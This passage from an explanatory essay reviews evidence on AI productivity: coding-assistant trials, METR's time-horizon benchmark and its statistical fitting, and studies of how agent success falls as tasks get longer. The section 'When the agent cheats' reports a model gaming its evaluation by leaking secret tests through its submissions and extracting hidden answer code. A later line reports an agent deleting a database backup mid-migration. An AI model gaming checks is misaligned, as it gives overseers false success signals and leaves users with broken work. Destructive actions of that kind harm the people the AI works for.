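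Experience probably matters too, though the evidence is less consistent. Peng and colleagues found larger benefits for less experienced developers, but at Google, engineers who spent more of their day on code were faster with AI. That finding doesn't contradict METR's, since someone can code all day without knowing a particular project well.

The largest experiments counted output instead of time. Cui, Demirer and colleagues gave some developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large American company access to an AI coding assistant, then compared how many pull requests (proposed code changes) developers with and without access produced. According to a summary in *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the three experiments covered 4,867 developers, and the average gain was 26%. Junior developers gained most, while senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing.

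If developers worked the same hours and the changes were the same size, making 26% more changes would mean spending about 21% less time on each, which is close to the estimate from Google. But people with AI may split their work into smaller changes, which is why METR had its developers list their tasks first. These experiments included more people, with a wider range of experience, than METR's, but METR could be more certain that the work stayed the same.

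Some trials also tested what people had learned. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a trial that Shen and Tamkin ran for Anthropic, in which professional software engineers used a programming library that was new to them. Engineers with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards than those without it, and did not finish significantly faster. Based on screen recordings, engineers who handed the work to the AI seemed to learn less than those who stayed engaged with it, but they chose for themselves how to use it, so handing over the work may not have caused the difference.

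*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an online study. People with a coding agent got more of the first task right but understood the code less well, and did no better when they later had to extend it. They still preferred having the agent. A trial that times only the first task would miss any time people lose later because they don't understand the code.

Newer agents haven't helped everywhere. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) compares robotics developers working with and without an agent on six tasks. On the first day, those with the agent finished only three of their 12 attempts within the time limit, and on every task they needed at least as long as those without it. On one half-hour task, both developers with the agent ran out of time, while the two without it finished in 14 and 26 minutes. The developers rated the tasks as slightly harder with the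 agent, so they weren't misled about its effect. With so few people, though, one slow developer could change the result.

### A trial outside software

Few trials measure both assistance and near-autonomous work. One social science example is *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, in which Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and AI can check published research. They randomly divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team a published study with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors in the code and propose further checks of the study's conclusions.

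Some teams worked without AI, and others used ChatGPT as they liked. The "AI-led" teams were not allowed to read the article, the code or the data. They had to pass everything to ChatGPT and follow its guidance, but they could run its code on their own computers if ChatGPT failed to run it.

| | Without AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
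| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

AI assistance did not significantly change how quickly teams reproduced the results or how many teams succeeded. AI-led teams were slower, and only 37% of them succeeded. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are far weaker than current agents, so that figure is poor evidence of what AI can do alone now. It also isn't a true unaided success rate, because people wrote the prompts.

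The results for major errors, those that could affect a study's conclusions, are more worrying for anyone who relies on time saved. AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many of these errors as unassisted teams, though they worked about as fast and reproduced almost as many results. The differences in minor errors could be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues also saw signs that teams with more AI experience found errors faster, but the groups were small and the evidence is weak.

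The consultants in Dell'Acqua's study had a similar problem on a different kind of work. They finished sooner with GPT-4 but gave more wrong answers. Anthropic is running a randomised experiment that gives quantitative social scientists access to Claude Code. It plans to publish the results, which should provide more evidence on current tools.

### Time saved with a person in charge

Randomised trials assign access to AI at random, so they can establish that AI caused a change in working time, at least for the people, tasks and tools studied. Estimates from chat transcripts or companies' output records usually lack random assignment. But the trials measure how long people take when working with AI, and we can't work out the AI's own success rate from that.

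If the instructions for the one-hour billing repair take five minutes to write, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and needs a ten-minute check gives an expected time of 33 minutes. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time but needs a 25-minute check gives the same expected time. A trial would find a 45% saving for both, although the second agent fails a sixth as often.

Becker and colleagues therefore had to test agents separately to learn how well the agents worked alone. In preliminary work on several of the same projects, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right. They still didn't meet the full requirements, typically because they left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules.

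METR's trial also couldn't count errors that surfaced later, because the clock stopped once a developer had dealt with the reviewer's comments. Becker and colleagues argue that the projects' strict reviews let few mistakes through, which is plausible for these projects but less so for a company that accepts code after a quick look. Brodeur and colleagues could measure what their teams had missed because they had chosen studies with errors they already knew about. An ordinary trial of time saved has no list of known errors to check the finished work against.

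## Benchmarks of how long a task AI agents can finish alone

Benchmarks directly measure how often an agent succeeds alone, but most scores are hard to relate to work. Knowing that an agent passed 70% of some test doesn't tell a programmer whether to give it a two-hour fix to a billing system. METR's time horizon, the best-known attempt to solve this problem, expresses what an agent can do alone in terms of how long the work would take a person.

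METR's chart of time horizons has become unusually influential for a benchmark. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the New York Times has compared it to Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They add that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

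METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. An agent might have to look up a fact that is easy to find online, write a single function in a program, or build a working classifier (a model that sorts data into categories).

METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks. They work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. About four people typically attempt each task. METR ignores the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n values. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. According to Nguyen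 and Fithian, METR has no usable times for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's estimate instead.

Each task has to be a single piece of work that is hard to split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Repairing a complicated system in which each fix exposes another fault is closer to what METR means by a long task.

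METR then tests the agent, starting with a small separate set of tasks that staff use to choose a scaffold and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. They run the agent about six times on each task in the main suite, with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. Each run ends in a pass or a fail, and staff check suspicious passes for cheating. Agents that succeed are usually several times faster than a person, but their speed doesn't affect the score.

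METR now has a human completion time and a success rate for every task. It fits a logistic curve, a standard S-shaped curve for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to the agent's success against the logarithm of human time. The curve has a simple formula:

odds of success = (h50 / t)^b

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% success rate means odds of 1 and an 80% success rate means odds of 4. The time a human takes to complete the task is t, and the agent's 50% time horizon is h50. When t equals h50, the odds are 1 for any b. Doubling t divides the odds by 2^b, so a large b means the agent's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer.

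METR chooses the h50 and b that make the agent's actual passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to tasks that have many close relatives in the suite, so that twenty versions of one puzzle don't dominate the result. To find the horizon for any other success rate p, it rearranges the formula:

horizon at p = h50 × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/b)

### A worked example

In February 2026 METR published a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 63 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that was then its top scorer. METR corrected these figures less than two weeks later, but the original figures are convenient for showing how the formula works.

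The 50% horizon is 870 minutes, which is 13.8 times as long as the 80% horizon of 63 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so 13.8^b = 4, and b is log 4 ÷ log 13.8, or about 0.53. The 50% horizon is 7.25 times as long as a two-hour billing repair, so the odds of completing the repair are 7.25^0.53, or about 2.9 to 1, which is a success rate of 74%. For a task that takes a person a 40-hour week, the same curve gives 37%.

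| Success rate | Task length at which the curve predicts it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14.5 hours |
| 80% | 63 minutes |
| 90% | 14 minutes |
| 95% | 3 minutes |
| 99% | 9 seconds |

If the curve is right, an employer could give this agent a task of nearly two days' work if failing half the time is acceptable, but only three minutes' work if the limit is one failure in twenty.

Agents often succeed every time or fail every time on a given task, though some tasks give mixed results. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted the same task several times, the results were all passes or all failures in 83% of cases. If the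 attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

The nine seconds in the table is an extrapolation, and a comparison with GPT-5 shows that it means little. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes. Extrapolating from that and the 50% horizon gives a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds. This would be three times as long as Opus 4.6's, although GPT-5 is an older model with a much shorter 50% horizon.

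This happens because a single curve has to fit tasks of every length. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, but a steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so each one pushes the fit toward a shallower curve. This lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon, and the distortion is greatest at 99%.

A research note that METR published in March 2026 demonstrates the effect by counting every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

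The same note reports results with b held equal across all models. Putting each version's 50% and 80% horizons into the formula gives the implied 99% horizon.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published in February 2026 | 14.5 hours | 63 minutes | 9 seconds |
| After METR's correction in March | 12 hours | about 70 minutes | 19 seconds |
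| Same b for every model | about 8.3 hours | about 95 minutes | about 2 minutes |
| Failures on short tasks changed to successes | 9 hours | just over 2 hours | about 4 minutes |

The 50% horizon varies by less than a factor of two, while the implied 99% horizon varies by a factor of nearly thirty. None of these figures measures how Opus 4.6 performs when it must be right 99% of the time.

Measuring a 99% time horizon properly would take many more tasks. The statistical rule that Lijo uses requires about 300 successes without a failure, on tasks of similar length, to show that a failure rate is below 1%, and METR's whole suite has only 228 tasks. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to get reliable human times. One broken task could also change the result. Even people might have only a short 99% horizon, since the March note mentions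 research that puts human failure rates on trivial tasks between one in 200 and one in 100.

METR expects time horizons at high success rates to grow in much the same way as the 50% and 80% horizons, whose trends are very similar. If so, an employer could estimate how quickly the tasks that agents finish reliably are getting longer, but not how long those tasks are now.

### Growth from 2019 to early 2026

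Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 and applied it to models going back to 2019. The 50% horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about five minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. METR reports that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line.

Growth already appeared to be speeding up in 2024, though the evidence came from only a handful of models. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 METR switched to Time Horizon 1.1, which uses the same method with a larger set of tasks. Measured this way, the horizons of recent models had doubled about every three and a half months, or grown roughly tenfold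 in a year.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | about 70 minutes |

These figures come from different versions of the analysis, so small differences don't mean much. But the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is more than five times as long as GPT-5's, while its 80% horizon is less than three times as long as GPT-5's. An employer who needs reliable work might conclude that the length of task AI can finish reliably is growing more slowly than the headline 50% horizon.

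Some of this gap probably comes from the curve fitting. If every model is fitted with the same b, the 80% horizon is always about a fifth of the 50% horizon, and the two grow at the same rate. In the March note, METR found that this simpler method predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the method used for its chart. On that evidence, the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is probably too high and its 80% figure too low.

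The speed of the rise surprised people who follow the subject closely. In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came out weeks later, and in March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast had been much too conservative.

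Faster growth in time horizons does not show that AI is improving faster at everything. Epoch AI also found faster progress on several measures, but mostly in programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes it easier to train models by trial and error. METR has found that time horizons are growing exponentially in other fields too, but their lengths differ greatly between fields. It expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

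### How certain the figures are

METR has very few long tasks, and none over 30 hours. The strongest models pass most of the short and medium ones, so their horizons depend on a small number of results on the longest tasks. METR estimates the resulting uncertainty by bootstrapping. It draws many random samples from its task families, tasks and attempts, recalculates the horizon for each sample, and measures how much the horizon varies.

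In November 2025 METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Cotra notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of any task in the suite. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

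The choice of tasks can greatly affect a model's measured horizon. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from a few RE-Bench tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 completed every time and Opus 4.5 had always failed. Training on published answers could produce such a jump, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

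The correction in March removed a penalty on steep slopes from METR's code. The penalty had made every curve too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of recent models by as much as a fifth. Removing it lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 14.5 hours to 12. The logistic curve also has several reasonable alternatives, including one that treats failure as a risk the agent faces throughout a task. For recent models, these alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most of the results stay inside METR's confidence intervals, mainly because the intervals are so wide.

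METR's confidence intervals leave out another source of error, the uncertainty in how long tasks take people. METR compared different people's times on the same tasks and estimated that 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of the true length. For experts' estimates, the factor is about four. If a task is listed at two hours because one person took that long, its true length could be 40 minutes or six hours.

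These errors probably make METR's longest tasks look longer than they are, because the largest of many noisy measurements are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates. Correcting for this might cut the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. For Opus 4.6, the correction gives a 50% horizon of about 7 hours 40 minutes on all tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks alone. Published and reanalysed figures for this model range from just over 5 hours to 14.5 hours.

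Another bias works in the opposite direction because METR uses only successful human attempts. If one person finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after five, the task's recorded length is two hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that accounting for failed attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

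However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, and the growth rate would stay the same. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the growth rate. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them faster than an average professional and make them look too short. ErnestScribbler mentions this possibility, which only METR has the data to test.

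Even with perfect human times, a task that takes a person ten times as long need not be ten times as hard for an AI, or harder by any fixed amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students at the same time. A simplified version of their model is

log odds of success = ability of the AI − b × difficulty of the task

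METR's method in effect assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of the relationship from the data instead. They found that difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range, but barely changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

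The flat stretch mainly affects models from around GPT-4's time, whose horizons fell between two and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the new and old methods give nearly the same results. After rescaling, the models' estimated abilities also match METR's published horizons almost exactly. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth on METR's chart, but they suggest that the chart may track general ability at software tasks more closely than it tracks time. They also see no reason for difficulty to keep rising at a steady rate on tasks longer than those in the suite.

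In some kinds of work, the time people need is a poor guide to whether AI will succeed. METR found little connection between the two when it tried the method on questions about videos, so a time horizon for those questions would not mean much.

### When the agent cheats

A benchmark that scores answers automatically can reward an agent for fooling the scoring program. This problem affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reported on 26 June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same basic scaffold. It counts a model as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

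| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

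METR's usual rule of counting every cheating run as a failure makes the most sense for someone deciding whether to delegate work. If an agent makes the billing tests pass by tampering with them, the shop's customers still get the wrong bills. But the rule may understate what the agent can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks if cheating had been impossible. METR thinks the wording of the instructions and the prompts in the scaffold can affect how often a model cheats. The horizon therefore depends on the agent's behaviour as well as its skill.

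### The update of November 2026

METR released a new version of its measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks than those in the earlier suite, as well as more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The paper's full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, almost the same rate as on Time Horizon 1.1. Exponential growth has therefore continued on longer tasks, and the limit of about 16 hours in the spring came from the test rather than the models.

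The working week presumably refers to a 50% success rate, METR's usual headline figure. In the earlier results, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6, and about a fifth when every model shared the same b. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours, those ratios put the 80% horizon at roughly four to eight hours. An employer who can accept one failure in five could then delegate between half a day's and a full day's work, provided that it resembles METR's tasks.

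Longer tasks make it harder to measure how long humans take. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Paying several professionals to spend weeks on each task is expensive, and some of them will fail. If the new estimates are about as accurate as the earlier ones, a task that METR lists at 40 hours could plausibly take anywhere from 10 to 160. Errors on individual tasks partly average out, but a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate long tasks would not.

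METR also included work that a program can't score. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR's researchers might use, and the researchers graded the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

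Models are improving at open-ended tasks such as designing evaluations. Faisal reports that METR rated every model's evaluation designs "clearly below the bar" a year before Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". But METR has only a few such tasks, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. Matt Putz, one of the contributors, told MIT Technology Review that tasks requiring judgement are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers who studied agent reliability, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

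Given these results, it is risky to assume that an agent with a time horizon of one working week could do a week of office work, because office tasks seldom come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. Even on METR's ordinary tasks, work that passes the test may still need changes before anyone can use it.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. On real tasks at an 80% success rate, Naam finds a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart for models of the same general ability gives roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

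The exact ratios are doubtful, because Naam had to extrapolate METR's horizons from scores on a different index, and neither company chose its tasks the way METR does. Employees may also give agents jobs that depend on knowledge nobody has written down, which would shorten the horizon, and METR deliberately excludes such jobs from its tasks. But METR's known measurement errors are too small to explain the gap, since most of them change a horizon by a factor of two or three. Much of the gap probably reflects a real difference between well-specified tasks and the work that employees give agents.

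## What happens to success as tasks get longer

METR's curve shows how quickly an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but not why it falls. The simplest explanation is that a longer task has more steps, and each step is another chance to make a mistake that ruins the result.

### How small errors compound

Suppose the online shop asks an agent to move its billing code to a new payment provider, which takes 100 steps. At each step, the agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake that it doesn't repair. This is its step error rate, so its step accuracy is 99%. If errors are independent and any one of them makes the job fail, the agent succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Under the same assumptions, an agent with step accuracy q completes a task of n steps with probability q^n.

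Setting q^n equal to a target success rate s and taking logarithms gives the number of steps the agent can take at that rate:

n = ln(s) ÷ ln(q)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | 2 | none |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Once errors are rare, halving the step error rate doubles the number of steps an agent can complete with the same chance of success. An agent with 99.9% step accuracy can therefore complete ten times as many steps as one with 99%, though the two would score almost the same on a test of short questions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to argue that progress on short tests can slow while the length of tasks models can finish keeps growing exponentially.

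They also measured how many steps leading models could complete. Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number, and had to add up the numbers for a long series of those words. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80% success, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, these results imply step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. GPT-5 could add about 18 times as many numbers as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its step accuracy was less than a fifth of a percentage point higher.

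### The half-life model

Steps are hard to count in real work, because one agent might read and edit a file in a single step while another takes five. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to human completion time. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon, its success rate on a task of length t is

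2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by repeating the process.

The model also fixes the ratios between time horizons. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes.

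When Ord proposed his constant-failure-rate model, METR's best result was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, well within the uncertainty. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 fit less well, with 80% horizons only about a tenth to a fifth as long as their 50% horizons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of about 0.6 in the original data, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. With that slope, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Agents therefore do worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant failure rate would predict.

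Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on:

success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The half-life model is the special case where κ is 1 and the failure rate is constant. If κ is below 1, the failure rate falls over time. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every AI model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for most of the leading ones. For people it was about 0.37. Ord accepted this evidence in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and abandoned the constant rate.

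With a κ of 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has a 99% horizon of about two minutes, compared with 35 minutes in the half-life model. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that the 99% horizon from Hamilton's curve is a twentieth as long as the one from METR's.

### Mixing easy and hard tasks

The flat curve could come from a mix of easy and hard tasks, even if the failure rate is constant within each task. For example, half of the tasks in a benchmark might be easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and the other half hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. If the failure rate instead fell during a task, an agent that had worked for an hour without a mistake would be less likely to fail in the next hour.

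| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 97% | 50% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 25% | 59% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 6% | 47% |
| 4 hours | 76% | 0.4% | 38% |

Between one hour and two, the average falls from 59% to 47%. With a single half-life, it would have fallen to 35%. The average falls more slowly because the agent already fails most of the hard tasks at one hour, so extra length lowers success mainly on the easy ones. In this example, the 50% horizon is 97 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, or about a fifth as long, the same ratio as in METR's average.

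Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that whenever the 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce exactly the same curve. So can tasks in which the failure rate rises from start to finish. Success rates at different task lengths therefore can't be used to determine whether an agent's failure rate rises or falls as it works.

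Zhao reanalysed METR's individual runs, which include repeated attempts at the same tasks, and found no evidence that the failure rate falls during a task. For several of the best models, it seemed to rise. But that conclusion depends on the assumption that the beginning of a long task is no harder than a short task of the same kind.

Zhao tested the assumption with arithmetic puzzles in which each number depends on the one before. Each of 100 puzzles came in a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version, but in only 573 of 800 at the long version. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, although these added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

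The model did even worse on the second half of the long puzzles. If both halves had been equally hard, its chance of finishing all 48 steps would have been the square of its chance of finishing 24. Its actual success rate was about 50 percentage points lower than that. But when Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new puzzle, starting from the correct number, its error rate returned to roughly what it was on short puzzles.

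Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the shared steps of longer puzzles. Neither model used tools, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for a strong agent repairing billing code. But the result shows that the failure rate within a task can't safely be inferred from success on tasks of different lengths.

### Studies that vary the length of the task

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports the largest experiment on task length. Its 396 tasks, written for the study, cover software, web research and document processing, with equal numbers in each of four length groups. Ten open-weight models attempted every task three times in each of two scaffolds, completing 23,392 runs. The table gives success rates in the simpler scaffold.

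| | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 8.1% |

Models varied widely around this average. The strongest still completed about 80% of the longest tasks, while the success rates of weak models such as Mistral Nemo had already fallen sharply on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes.

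Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than compounding errors would predict, but their examples are weak models, and their calculation treats a long task as four times the length of a short one. The same calculation predicts that DeepSeek V3 would succeed on about 74% of tasks between 30 minutes and two hours, but it succeeded on 85%. If the failure rate per minute of human time were constant, a model that scores 93% on five-minute tasks would score less than 18% on two-hour ones, whereas DeepSeek V3 scored 80%.

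One reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps it takes an AI. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. When Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for unfinished work, the average score for software fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. For document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

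Longer tasks may also be harder from the start, as in Zhao's puzzles. DeepSeek V3 failed before completing the first part of a task in 2% of runs on the shortest tasks and 11% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues attribute such failures to agents sticking with an early mistake, but a harder first part would have the same effect. Giving agents a notepad for important facts didn't help any of the ten models on long tasks and made some worse.

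*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, September 2026) reports a much steeper fall. It covers 10,664 runs by nine models on artificial tasks such as updating account balances. In the task most like an agent's work, the model had to follow a chain of hidden links, calling a tool to reveal each one.

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
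| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

Compounding Qwen2.5-72B's success rate at eight links predicts 75% success at 16 links, but Mittal observed only 13%. Someone who tested the model only on chains of up to four links would have thought it perfectly reliable.

The study describes every model as collapsing from near-perfect success, but the weakest model never solved the task, and another scored higher on four links than on two. Every percentage is close to a multiple of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs. Most of the models are also small or old. Agents that complete tasks as long as a working week don't fail after 16 steps, so the table is poor evidence of what current agents can do.

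Mittal's projections for real work are doubtful too. Using an average step reliability of 0.61, the study projects 42% success over eight steps and 24% over a hundred. But 0.61^8 is about 2%, and 0.61^100 is practically zero. The projections may be averages over models and tasks whose reliability varies widely. If so, a few combinations of model and task with near-perfect reliability would account for most of the predicted successes.

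Mittal also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the amount of text the model has to read. Shortening the record of earlier steps made success fall faster as tasks got longer. Putting all the steps into a single message lowered success overall, but success still fell with length at about the usual rate. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, and warns companies against shortening an agent's record to save money.

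Zhao's puzzles suggest the opposite, since longer instructions made the same steps harder. The experiments may not conflict, because Mittal removed parts of the record that the model might have needed, while Zhao added material that the early steps didn't need. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that researchers often confuse task length, the amount of text a model can read at once, and whether a system retains information between steps. They consider it an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over long runs.

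Stronger models also struggle with longer tasks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude, lengthening tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. The number of steps that caused trouble depended on the type of work. An agent controlling a simulated robot could move one block reliably but fail completely at a three-step job, while agents using websites could handle a similar number of steps.

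Failures of planning and memory became more common as tasks got longer. In one planning failure, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before the transfer finished. An AI model assigned most of these causes, but it agreed well with human experts on a sample of 40 runs.

### Why failures can speed up

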